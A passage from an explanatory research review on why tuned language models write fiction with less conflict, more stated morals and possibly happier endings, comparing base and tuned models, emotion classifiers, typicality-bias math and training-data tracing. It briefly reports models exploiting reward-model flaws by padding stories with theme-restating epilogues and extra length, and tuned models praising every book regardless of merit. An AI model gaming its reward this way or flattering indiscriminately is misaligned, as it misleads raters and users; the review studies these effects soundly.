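*StoryScope* and Brei et al. both derived their prompts from human stories, so each AI story has a human counterpart with a similar premise. But the human author started with nothing and discovered a theme, while the model received a summary in which another model had already stated the theme.

*StoryScope* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to convey each story's essence, theme and style in one paragraph of at most 120 words. One of the resulting prompts is about the bioarchaeologist Temperance Brennan, who helps the police with two cases of burned human remains. The writer is supposed to show how the work challenges her detachment, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead", so a model that ends with a paragraph on what Brennan has learned is following the prompt. The gap between 52% and 77% for narrators who explain the theme must partly reflect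 prompts like this one, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

The same objection applies to subplots, which a one-paragraph summary will usually leave out. Length matters too, because short stories have less room for a second plot, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi wrote about 3,000 words per story, roughly half the human average. GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote slightly more than the human authors did, so length can't explain their share of the difference. A classifier using only the narrative features scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human and AI stories apart, both before and after the researchers matched the stories by length. The overall difference therefore survives matching by length, though some of the individual percentages in the table might not.

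Gemini 3 Flash may also have recognised machine prose and answered the questions accordingly. When the researchers removed clichés, purple prose and other telltale habits from 278 Gemini stories without changing the plots, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, which is partial evidence against that explanation.

### An audit of the coding

*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (Payam, November 2026) audits the same collection to examine how much of the similarity between the five models comes from the prompts and how far the features can be trusted. The audit used 51,240 of the AI stories and none of the human ones.

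To study the prompts, Payam measured how far apart two models' stories were on 213 of the features. One comparison used stories written from the same prompt, and the other used stories written from different prompts on similar subjects. The result is an index:

index = (distance with similar prompts − distance with the same prompt) ÷ distance with similar prompts

If the two distances were 0.50 and 0.30, the index would be 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.40. The actual average was 0.409, so two models answering the same prompt wrote stories that were, on average, about 41% closer together than those of two models answering similar prompts.

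The index fell to 0.250 when Payam kept only the 690 prompts that had a very close match elsewhere in the collection, and to 0.174 under a stricter cutoff. We would expect this drop if a prompt's details determine much of the story's structure, although the stricter comparisons also used a different and smaller set of prompts. The drop is a reason to be cautious about treating the models' similar stories as proof of shared taste. It also supports the worry about reverse-engineered prompts, since a prompt that shapes structure this strongly could also shape the ending.

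Payam then recoded 14 of the features in 400 stories, without seeing the original answers. On the same stories and features, the index was 0.380 with the original coding and 0.187 with the new one. In the 200 stories with a published item-by-item comparison, the two codings matched for 85.5% of stories on whether the narration was in the first or third person, but for only 34.5% on the degree of closure and 28.5% on how much initiative the protagonist takes.

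That seems to weaken any claim about tidy endings, but it isn't decisive. Closure was rated on a scale, and the count includes near misses as disagreements. Payam also worked alone and started from labels that an AI had suggested, so the new answers aren't a gold standard. In the original researchers' own check, two people answered 240 questions about 12 stories, and their agreement with Gemini was much better (0.84 out of a possible 1). None of the five features in the table above was among the 14 that Payam recoded.

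One of the 14 was the overall shape of the story's arc, probably the closest the known features come to measuring a happy or unhappy ending. The codings agreed on it for 77% of stories. Arc shape isn't among the thirty core features, so any difference between people and models was too small, too unstable or too uneven across the five models to qualify. In 2024, Tian and colleagues reported a very large difference in arcs for GPT-4. If all five models here had shown a difference that large, arc shape would have had a good chance of making the list. Its absence is only weak evidence that they didn't, because the two studies used different kinds of stories and may have defined arcs differently. The answers for every AI story are public, so anyone could count how many of the arcs end low.

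Payam points out that for a fair human comparison, researchers would need to give people the same prompts and collect new stories. They can't use the human stories already in the collection because the prompts came from those stories.

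## The same model before and after tuning

Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of a base model with its tuned versions, giving them all the same unfinished stories. Their results are good evidence that tuning removes anger and disapproval from stories, but they don't show that it makes the stories happier.

### One model at four stages

The experiment used OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Li and colleagues compared the base model with the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. All four have the same architecture and base training, so tuning is the main difference between them.

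The human stories included 3,023 published in the *New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019 and 230 from Tell Me a Story, whose 28 writers worked from prompts in workshops. The other 100 came from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from each cut, and the rest of the original story served as the human continuation.

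A classifier then gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. The conflict family is anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it measures hostile feeling in a sentence, not opposition between characters. When Anders burns the log and says "Nobody will ask", he and Marit are in deep conflict, but a classifier that reads the sentence alone might well label it neutral.

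The table gives the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion family | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Sadness | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
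| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

By the end of tuning, conflict is well under half the human level. Surprise and curiosity have also fallen below their human levels, and neutral sentences make up most of the difference.

Happiness hasn't risen in the same way. Warmth, which includes love, joy and gratitude, ends up slightly below the human level, while sadness and fear end up slightly above it. Relief and optimism belong to the "other" family, which ends up almost level with the human stories, although a rise in relief could be offsetting a fall in another emotion in that family.

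The table also shows how a drop in anger could be mistaken for a rise in happiness. Conflict, fear and sadness account for 36.6% of the human sentences and 28.9% of the RLVR ones. A single valence score might therefore rate the RLVR continuations as more positive, even though they contain a little less warmth and a little more sadness. The same effect could have contributed to the mood curve that Tian and colleagues drew for GPT-4's film plots.

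The tuned stories are still eventful. In one human story, a snorkeler floats happily until a bell calls everyone back to the boat for lunch. In the RLVR continuation, a shadow moves along the sand and the snorkeler freezes.

### How far to trust the emotion labels

The classifier was trained on sentences labelled by GPT-5.5. In a test on 1,000 further sentences, it found about half of those that GPT-5.5 had put in the conflict family and 72% of those labelled as sadness. It found only one of the 19 labelled as caring, which is part of the warmth family. If tuned models write many caring sentences, the table could be missing most of them, so the finding about warmth is less reliable than the one about conflict.

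Li and colleagues argue that classifier errors can only have made the gap between people and the model look smaller, because the same classifier labeled the text from both. In their simulation, errors at the measured rate shrank a true gap of about 20 points to about 10. This argument assumes that the classifier makes the same mistakes on human and model text, but the researchers measured its mistakes on literary prose from outside the experiment, with none of the models' continuations.

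A second, more reassuring check used all the classifier's label probabilities for each sentence. The main analysis counts only the most likely label, so a small change in the classifier's confidence can move a sentence from one family to another. With all the probabilities included, the gap between human and RLVR text in emotional charge (conflict plus surprise and curiosity) narrowed only from 20.3 to 16.9 points.

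### The base model's angry sentences

The base model's *New Yorker* continuations exceed the human level of conflict by more than the tuned ones fall short of it. Nearly half of their sentences express anger or disapproval, and few are neutral. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally intense genres are overrepresented in web text, but some of the excess is probably an artifact of the experiment.

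The base continuations average about 41 words per sentence, compared with about 16 for the human authors. Each sentence gets just one label, and a longer sentence is more likely to contain something angry, so it is less likely to count as neutral. The software split the text only where ordinary punctuation was followed by a capital letter, a quotation mark or an opening bracket, so it would treat a badly punctuated passage as one very long sentence.

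The sampling settings may have made the base model's writing worse. Temperature controls how often a program picks unlikely tokens. At a temperature of 1, it follows the model's own probabilities. Li and colleagues used 1.2, which raises each probability to the power 1/1.2 and rescales the results to add up to 1. A token that was 1,000 times less likely than the leading candidate becomes only about 316 times less likely. They also excluded the least likely tokens, which limits the damage, but a high temperature usually harms a base model's writing more than a tuned model's because the base model spreads its probability over more tokens.

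The drop in conflict from 46.7% to 7.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what tuning does. Length is less of a problem when comparing people with the RLVR model, because the model's sentences average about 15 words, close to the human figure.

The two amateur collections provide a better starting point. In both, the base model's share of conflict is close to the human one:

| Conflict, % of sentences | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
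|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

The fully tuned model's stories have about half the human level of conflict. The base model's match with the human level may be partly luck, because its sentences are about twice as long as the human authors' here too. But the tuned model's sentences are only slightly longer than the human authors', which if anything should have raised its conflict score.

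In the amateur stories from StoryStar, 38.8% of the RLVR sentences are neutral, almost the same as the human share of 38.6%, which complicates the idea that neutral narration replaces strong feeling. By subtraction, the families other than conflict, surprise and neutral together account for 43.9% of the RLVR sentences, compared with 38.2% in the human stories. These families include warmth, sadness and fear, but the paper reports them separately only for the *New Yorker*, so the published figures don't show whether tuning made the StoryStar continuations warmer, sadder or more frightening.

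### Only the tuned models had instructions

The base model received only the beginning of the story. The tuned models also received a request to continue it "to its conclusion" in about as many words as the author had used, keeping the same tone, style and voice. The change from Base to SFT therefore combines the effects of training and the request.

A model's style can depend heavily on its prompt. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue texts after a short instruction and again after the long default prompt that ChatGPT used at the time. The style of its English continuations differed substantially between the two prompts.

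Li and colleagues tested this by putting the instruction in front of the story as plain text and giving both to the base model. For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's share of emotionally charged sentences fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. The SFT model's share was 36.5%, so the instruction alone produced about a quarter of the difference between the two models. Surprise and curiosity rose with the instruction, so conflict must have fallen by more than ten points without any tuning. For the amateur stories, the instruction hardly changed the share of emotionally charged sentences.

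The control is imperfect because a base model hasn't been trained to follow requests and may treat the instruction as just another part of the document. The control also left out the chat formatting that a tuned model has learned to respond to.

The clean comparison is between SFT and DPO, because both models received the same request in the same format. In the *New Yorker* stories, DPO modestly reduced conflict, from 10.6% to 8.4%, and reduced surprise and curiosity much more, from 26.0% to 13.6%. Sentence length could explain some of this, since the average fell from about 23 words to 16. In the amateur stories, sentence length barely changed, but conflict still fell by 22% in Tell Me a Story and 31% in StoryStar. These falls are the best evidence in the study that preference tuning itself reduces conflict. RLVR then lowered it only a little further.

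Warmth and sadness both rose slightly between SFT and DPO in the *New Yorker* continuations, by 1.2 and 2.0 points. A preference for happier stories should have raised warmth and lowered sadness.

### A more even pace

The instruction explains even less of a change in pacing. To measure pacing, the researchers converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distance from each sentence to the next. They then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average:

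unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

This ratio is 0.117 ÷ 1.133, or about 0.10, for the human *New Yorker* continuations and 0.095 ÷ 1.167, or about 0.08, for the RLVR model. The tuned model's jumps are slightly larger on average but more alike in size.

In one of the paper's examples, a human author skips without a transition from a singing session in a pub to "Election day is finally here". The RLVR model also moves the story forward, but it keeps the characters in the same conversation, planning a street dance.

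With the instruction added, the base model scored 0.100 on the *New Yorker* stories, almost the same as the human score of 0.101 in that test, while the DPO and RLVR models scored 0.079. The base model was also close to the human level on the amateur stories. Here the untuned model resembles the human authors, and tuning moves it away from them.

### Three other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Gemma-3-12B from Google, using one base model and one tuned model from each family. They report emotional charge for these models but do not report conflict separately. Each cell below gives the percentages for human, base and tuned text, in that order.

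| Model | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0 / 79.2 / 20.7 | 26.5 / 44.9 / 19.5 | 23.2 / 33.4 / 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0 / 67.6 / 38.9 | 25.4 / 43.8 / 29.1 | 22.6 / 30.0 / 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2 / 68.4 / 35.3 | 25.4 / 58.4 / 55.9 | 22.6 / 57.2 / 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1 / 55.1 / 32.8 | 25.4 / 48.0 / 27.9 | 22.6 / 46.9 / 24.9 |

The tuned version has less emotional charge than the base version in every case, but only OLMo ends up far below the human level. The other three tuned models are within about two points of it on the *New Yorker* stories and above it on the amateur ones. Tuning hardly changes Llama's level on the amateur stories. These models might still write less conflict than people do, with curiosity and surprise making up the difference, but the published figures don't show whether this happens.

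Li and colleagues consider the objection that tuning may work like a good editor, toning down overwrought prose. They reply that OLMo overshoots, ending up flatter than human fiction, and that it moves furthest from the *New Yorker*, which is the most heavily edited source. The first reply works for OLMo, but tuning brought the other three families closer to human writers in emotional charge, which is compatible with the editor theory.

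### Three kinds of story become one

The share of emotionally charged sentences in the human authors' writing ranges from 23.2% on StoryStar to 41.0% in the *New Yorker*, a spread of 17.8 points across the three collections. When the RLVR version of OLMo continues the same stories, the spread is only 3.3 points. The model's three sets of continuations are also almost indistinguishable in style. On the study's measure of stylistic distance, where 0 means no difference, the largest gap between collections is 0.61 for the human authors and 0.01 for the model.

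The base model has the opposite problem, with a spread of almost 46 points in emotional charge. The spread falls to about 12 after SFT and to under 4 after DPO. The instruction stays the same between SFT and DPO, so it can't explain that last drop. Sentence length might explain part of it, because the SFT model wrote much longer sentences for the *New Yorker* than for the amateur collections, but the DPO model didn't.

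The fully tuned OLMo wrote with about the same mix of emotions whether it was continuing a professional's story or an amateur's, even though the tuned models had instructions to keep the author's tone and style. The *New Yorker* prefixes also contained a lot of evidence about their authors, since each was at least 40% of the story.

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) describes a similar problem in older models. Hamilton collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models with successively more tuning, using prompts that specified an author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most heavily tuned, kept reusing the same names and story elements whichever author the prompt requested. The comparison included no untuned model, and the three models differed in more than their tuning, so the results support the pattern but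 can't establish its cause.

Tuning also makes the model's stories more alike. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each version of OLMo wrote from the same prefix. Their variation in style was 83% of the base model's level after SFT and 37% after DPO. A model could lose this much variety without favoring any particular kind of ending if it wrote its most likely continuation more often.

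### Other before-and-after comparisons

Other comparisons of base and tuned models have looked at predictability, style and poetry. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, the human writer's next sentence was typically a little over twice as surprising to a base model as the model's own. Tuning widened the gap in most model families. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, for example, the ratio on *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.15 to 2.99.

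The ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, one of two exceptions, went from 2.17 to 2.13. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiment, tuning nearly halved the same model's emotional charge on *New Yorker* stories. Tuning can therefore change the emotional content of a model's fiction without making its wording more predictable, although the two studies used different sampling settings and selections of stories.

Milička and colleagues gave each model the first 500 words of documents of many kinds, then compared the grammar and vocabulary of its continuations with the human originals. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters matched the originals best. On two of the six dimensions of style, the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from an older-style completion version mainly in fiction, while news and academic writing changed little. The completion version had also been preference-tuned,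 so this isn't a true before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that a chat model's habits may affect stories more than factual prose.

The closest result on pleasantness comes from a small poetry contest in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), in which people judged poems by Llama 3.1 and several tuned versions of it. They always rated the base model's poems the most original, but the tuned models did better on pleasantness. A pleasant poem can still be about something sad, so this doesn't establish a shift toward happy subjects, let alone happy endings.

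In an experiment with random numbers, tuned models asked for a whole number from 0 to 10 chose 7 far too often. The base models' choices were much closer to even, but 7 was already their most common answer. Tuning apparently exaggerated an existing lean, and it could do the same with happy endings.

Outside fiction, tuning doesn't shift the emotion in every model's writing in the same direction. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) measured expressions of frustration in continuations of other tasks, including number puzzles. The base models were broadly similar, but tuning increased frustration in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. In *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026), preference tuning moved summaries toward neutral sentiment, which resembles OLMo's *New Yorker* continuations more than a bias toward good news.

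### Nobody has counted the endings

No published study appears to have measured how often a base model and its tuned version end the same stories happily. The emotion shares in Li and colleagues' experiment and Nonaka and Perry's relationship scores are averages, so they reveal little about how the stories end.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because the OLMo models and the Tell Me a Story collection are public and human readers could judge how the characters are faring when each story stops. Both versions of the model should get the same instruction, and sampling at a temperature of 1 would avoid distorting the base model's probabilities.

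The main difficulty is getting the base model to finish its stories. In Li and colleagues' setup, a continuation stopped when the model produced an end marker or reached a length limit. A story cut off at the limit may have no ending to judge. Leaving out unfinished stories could bias the count, for example if cheerful stories tend to end sooner than bleak ones.

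## What in the training data and ratings could cause the lean

Four main factors could make a tuned model's stories end more happily than human ones. The stories in its tuning data may end happily. The people or models that rate its responses may score happy endings higher. Tuning may exaggerate whatever was already common, an effect known as sharpening. The lean may also come from pretraining, because much human writing builds up a conflict and then resolves it.

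Sharpening probably happens, but it doesn't explain the film plots well on its own. The most obvious explanation is that raters prefer happy endings, but it has been tested the least.

### Lighthouses in the tuning data

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace why tuned models reuse the same story elements. They sent five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, repeating each request 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words: three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and "lighthouse", which appeared in half of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

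The researchers then looked for the words in 2,700 recent novels and in OLMo's training data, which its developers publish. This table gives occurrences per million words:

| Word | The models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
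| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |

Novels, pretraining text and amateur fiction from Reddit can't explain the habit. The rates in the Reddit fiction are similar to those in novels. The names are much more common in the tuning data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words.

Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data because the words are more concentrated in the later training stages. They appear in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. But the SFT data is so much larger that it still contains about 70% of the stories with these words.

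A more serious gap is that Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response in each DPO pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs don't directly train the model to mention them more. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes the tracing as an end-to-end attribution, but Hamilton and Mimno conclude, more modestly, that the frequency of these stories in the training data doesn't explain how they came to dominate.

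They guess that safety training plays a part. Many of the stories in the tuning data are fan fiction or contain adult humor. A model that learns to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual content may fall back on the most harmless stories it has seen, such as those about an old man tending a lamp. Nobody has tested this, but harmless stories may also tend to end well, so safety training could cause happy endings without targeting them.

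A lighthouse keeper named Elias can drown or be rescued, so a preference about endings alone would not explain why models keep choosing that name. Something else in tuning makes the stories less varied, and it may also cause part of the lean toward happy endings.

A more direct test would be to count the happy endings in OLMo's SFT stories and in the preferred and rejected stories in its DPO pairs, but no one seems to have done so.

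### If raters like what is familiar

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that one reason tuning narrows a model's output is that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they favor familiar text even when it is no better. The idea draws on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have seen before or can process easily.

The argument is mathematical. Suppose that the reward for a response is

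reward = true quality + α log π_ref

Here π_ref is the probability the base model assigns to the response, a proxy for how familiar the text is. The number α is the weight raters put on familiarity, so α = 0 means they ignore it.

Let β be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. For any reward, the model that preference tuning aims for is known:

tuned probability ∝ π_ref × exp(reward ÷ β)

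The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", because the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Substituting the first formula into the second turns the familiarity term into another power of π_ref:

tuned probability ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which raises the share of likely responses and lowers the share of unlikely ones. DPO trains the model toward the same probabilities.

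Suppose that a base model reconciles Marit and Anders in 70% of its continuations, that both endings are equally good, and that α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Squaring the two shares gives 0.49 and 0.09, and 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) is about 0.84. Reconciliation rises from 70% to 84% although no rater cared whether the ending was happy. Sharpening favors happy endings only where they are already more common. If the base model had reconciled the pair in only 30% of its continuations, the same calculation would lower that share to 16%.

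This example treats each kind of ending as a single text, but the formula applies to individual texts. Suppose the 70% consists of 70 happy continuations with a probability of 1% each, and the 30% consists of three sad ones with 10% each. Squaring gives totals of 0.007 for the happy endings and 0.03 for the sad ones, so the happy share falls to 19%. Sharpening can therefore increase the share of a rarer kind of ending if its probability is concentrated in a few texts.

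### Is there a typicality bias?

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score, raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when the researchers measured predictability with one base model and 0.65 with another.

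There are two problems with applying this to stories. HelpSteer mostly contains ratings of an assistant's answers, and the more predictable of two equally correct answers may be rated higher because it is clearer. Also, *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula to predict how much sharpening to expect.

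The timing of the change also fits the theory poorly. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had two families of small open models write very short stories at each stage of tuning and measured how surprising each story was to a base model from the other family. Compared with stories written before SFT, the Zephyr model's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Nearly all of the change happened before the models were trained on any preference pairs. Typicality bias could still be responsible if the SFT examples came from models that already had it, but then it would act through the examples rather than the ratings.

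The same study also tested the models as judges, which matters because models now do much of the rating. Each model chose the better story in pairs written by the other model family. Tuning increased the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point in every case. The estimate is imprecise because the study used only ten writing prompts, but Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit at about five points, even for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Tuning therefore changed how these 7-billion-parameter models wrote much more than which stories they preferred, though human raters could still favor predictable stories.

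Tuned models can narrow their output even when raters probably wouldn't care about the content. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that had to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some combinations of model and dataset produced too much variety instead.

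Zhang and colleagues also found that users can undo some of the narrowing without retraining by asking for five responses with their probabilities instead of one response. This raises the variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. The same prompt could help separate the possible causes of happy endings. If sharpening produced them, the prompt should bring back many of the sad endings, but if tuning taught the model to favor happy endings, the five stories might differ in plot and still all end well. The published experiments measured variety and quality but not how the stories ended.

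### Sharpening and the film plots

The arc counts from Tian and colleagues provide a rough test of sharpening. Of the human plots, 14.6% followed Riches to Rags (a gradual fall) and 4.4% followed Rags to Riches (a gradual rise), a ratio of about 3.3 to 1. Sharpening should widen that gap, and an exponent of 2 would make the ratio about 11 to 1. In GPT-4's plots the order reversed, with 1.3% for the fall and 13.0% for the rise. Oedipus, another sad arc, was also more common than Rags to Riches in the human plots and far rarer in GPT-4's.

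If we treat each arc as a single outcome, sharpening can't make the less common arc the more common one, so something else would have to favor the rising arc directly. To get from the human ratio to GPT-4's, that effect would have to multiply the odds of a rising arc by about 33, or by about 110 if sharpening with an exponent of 2 worked against it. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the effect would appear as true quality, meaning that raters scored rising plots higher for some reason other than familiarity.

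The main weakness of this test is that sharpening acts on the base model's shares of rising and falling plots, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. With an exponent of 2, GPT-4 would reach its ten-to-one ratio if its base model already wrote about three rising plots for every falling one. Film writers lean the other way, but GPT-4's training text was not limited to films. The rising plots may also have gained because they were more alike, as in the example with three sad continuations, which is plausible given GPT-4's tendency to reuse an outline.

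Stated morals don't fit simple sharpening very well either. In *StoryScope*, narrators commented explicitly on the theme in 52% of human stories and 77% of AI stories, but an exponent of 2 would raise 52% to only 54%. The base models' shares are again unknown, and part of the rise probably comes from the prompts.

### What readers and reward models favor

If raters score happy endings higher, preference tuning would probably make them more common. Several recent studies find that readers like AI stories, but they don't show whether the endings are the reason.

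Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 people judge short stories by humans and AI. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. They did even better when readers believed a person had written them. The AI stories could differ from the human ones in many ways, including clarity and pace, so the result is only weak evidence about endings.

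*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) comes closer, because everyone read the same first half of a story and then ranked four versions of the second half. The study used 25 Japanese stories and 58 readers with backgrounds in creative writing. On average, the readers ranked ChatGPT-4's endings highest when the story's original author had edited them. Fully human endings came second, endings ChatGPT-4 wrote from a detailed prompt came third, and endings it wrote without guidance came last. Most of the differences were small. Still, if the model's default endings were especially appealing to readers like these, we would not expect them to come last. The edited endings also received the lowest marks for originality, so readers can prefer an ending without finding it more original.

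Ordinary readers and trained writers may want different things, so developers could get different endings depending on whom they ask for ratings. But neither study classified its endings as happy or sad. A better test would give raters two equally well-written endings to the same story that differ only in how the characters fare.

More is known about what reward models favor, though mostly from very short texts. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" As one would expect from that question, one model gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and some of its lowest to words like "killers" and "massacres".

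The reward models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones, and this pattern reversed when the question was negative. So they seem to respond to what the prompt asks for rather than just reward cheerfulness. If they treated stories the same way, a bleak ending to a bleak opening could score well. Christian and colleagues also found that the models overvalued common words, which resembles typicality bias.

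The clearest evidence from actual stories concerns morals and long endings. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training as models learn to exploit flaws in a reward model for high scores. One penalty for creative writing targets stories that continue past their natural end with epilogues and jumps forward in time, which "add no new conflict and merely restate the story's theme". Another targets overlong stories that outscored more focused ones. A reward model that favors length would encourage explained themes and drawn-out resolutions whether or not the characters end up happy.

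AI judges can share this blind spot, as when the EQ-Bench judge rated the top models' predictable stories above fiction from the *New Yorker*.

### Book reviews that are nearly always positive

The lean also appears outside fiction. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, took 742 books from the website Goodreads, with ten reader reviews of each, and had language models write up to ten reviews for each book. A classifier labeled every review as positive (1) or negative (0). The table shows how many books had an average above 0.95, which with ten or fewer reviews means every review was positive.

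| Reviewer | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, made from Llama-2 with SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat, made from Llama-2 with RLHF | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

Unlike the film study, this one includes a base model, whose reviews were much closer to the readers' reviews than those of either tuned version, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the lean here. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat were tuned separately from the same model. The increase from 44.7% for Vicuna to 82.1% for Llama-2-chat suggests that RLHF has a stronger effect than SFT, but their training also differed in other ways.

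Sharpening could explain more of this than it seems to. Suppose each review from the base model had a 75% chance of being positive, whatever the book. All ten reviews would then be positive for about 6% of books, which is close to the real figure. Sharpening with an exponent of 3.5 would raise the chance for each review to about 98%, and all ten would be positive for about 81% of books, almost exactly the figure for Llama-2-chat.

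That calculation assumes the model's reviews don't depend on which book it is reviewing. If they do reflect readers' opinions of each book, sharpening should make reviews of disliked books more negative. The real averages on Goodreads ranged from almost entirely negative to almost entirely positive, yet GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 praised every book every time. Either a book's reputation had little effect on their reviews, or tuning had trained them to be positive whatever the book.

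Asking for the review in the voice of a particular person cut Llama-2-chat's figure from 82.1% to 58.1%, but GPT-4's fell only to 97.6%.

These models are old, but newer ones show signs of the same lean. *Tastes without distinction* (2026) used models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic to simulate people answering a survey about music. The simulated people liked most genres more often than real respondents did. In the most extreme case, the share who liked folk music was 64 percentage points too high.

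Reviews and survey answers differ from stories. An assistant may praise a book because it has learned to be agreeable when giving opinions, but that habit may or may not affect what happens to the characters in stories it writes.

### Habits inherited from human stories

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, look for the cause in pretraining instead. They point out that people wrote most of the training text for other people to read, and argue that writers use heroes, opponents, rising tension and resolution to hold a reader's attention, even when writing about their own lives. A model that learns to predict such text will learn these patterns, which may then show up in everything it writes.

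Rigby and colleagues extend this to behavior that others attribute to tuning. For example, models are worse at playing villains than at playing virtuous characters, and the researchers who measured this mainly blamed safety training. Rigby and colleagues reply that safety training itself reflects a body of human writing in which kind and cooperative characters dominate. This makes their theory hard to refute, because almost any effect of tuning could be traced to human writing.

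The paper is a review of other people's work and contains no new experiment. It also lists several objections to its own argument:

- RLHF changes a model so much that it is hard to attribute its later behavior to the original text.
- Models can solve maths problems and write code, which storytelling patterns are unlikely to explain. Technical and explanatory writing may have shaped them more.
- In one experiment, people could often tell AI-written moral passages from human ones, but they rated the AI passages higher. If models simply copied human storytelling, their writing should seem more human.

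The last objection is fairly weak, since a model could learn from human writing and still produce a more polished version of it. The objection about RLHF is much stronger, and comparing base models with tuned ones can test it. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the base version of OLMo wrote about as much conflict as the amateur authors did, and the fully tuned version wrote about half as much. So the loss of conflict doesn't look inherited from human writing. The theory doesn't predict such a loss anyway, because human stories contain as much tension as resolution. Rigby and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that models will become more adversarial over a long conversation.

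Inheritance is a better explanation for tidy resolutions, which are already common in human stories. It could also work together with sharpening, with human writing making one kind of ending the most common and tuning exaggerating it. This could explain happy endings only if the base model writes them more often than sad ones when it continues the same stories. The tests Rigby and colleagues propose wouldn't show whether it does, because they mostly track how a model's behavior changes as a conversation gets longer.

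## Steering and a shifted prior over authors, defined and compared

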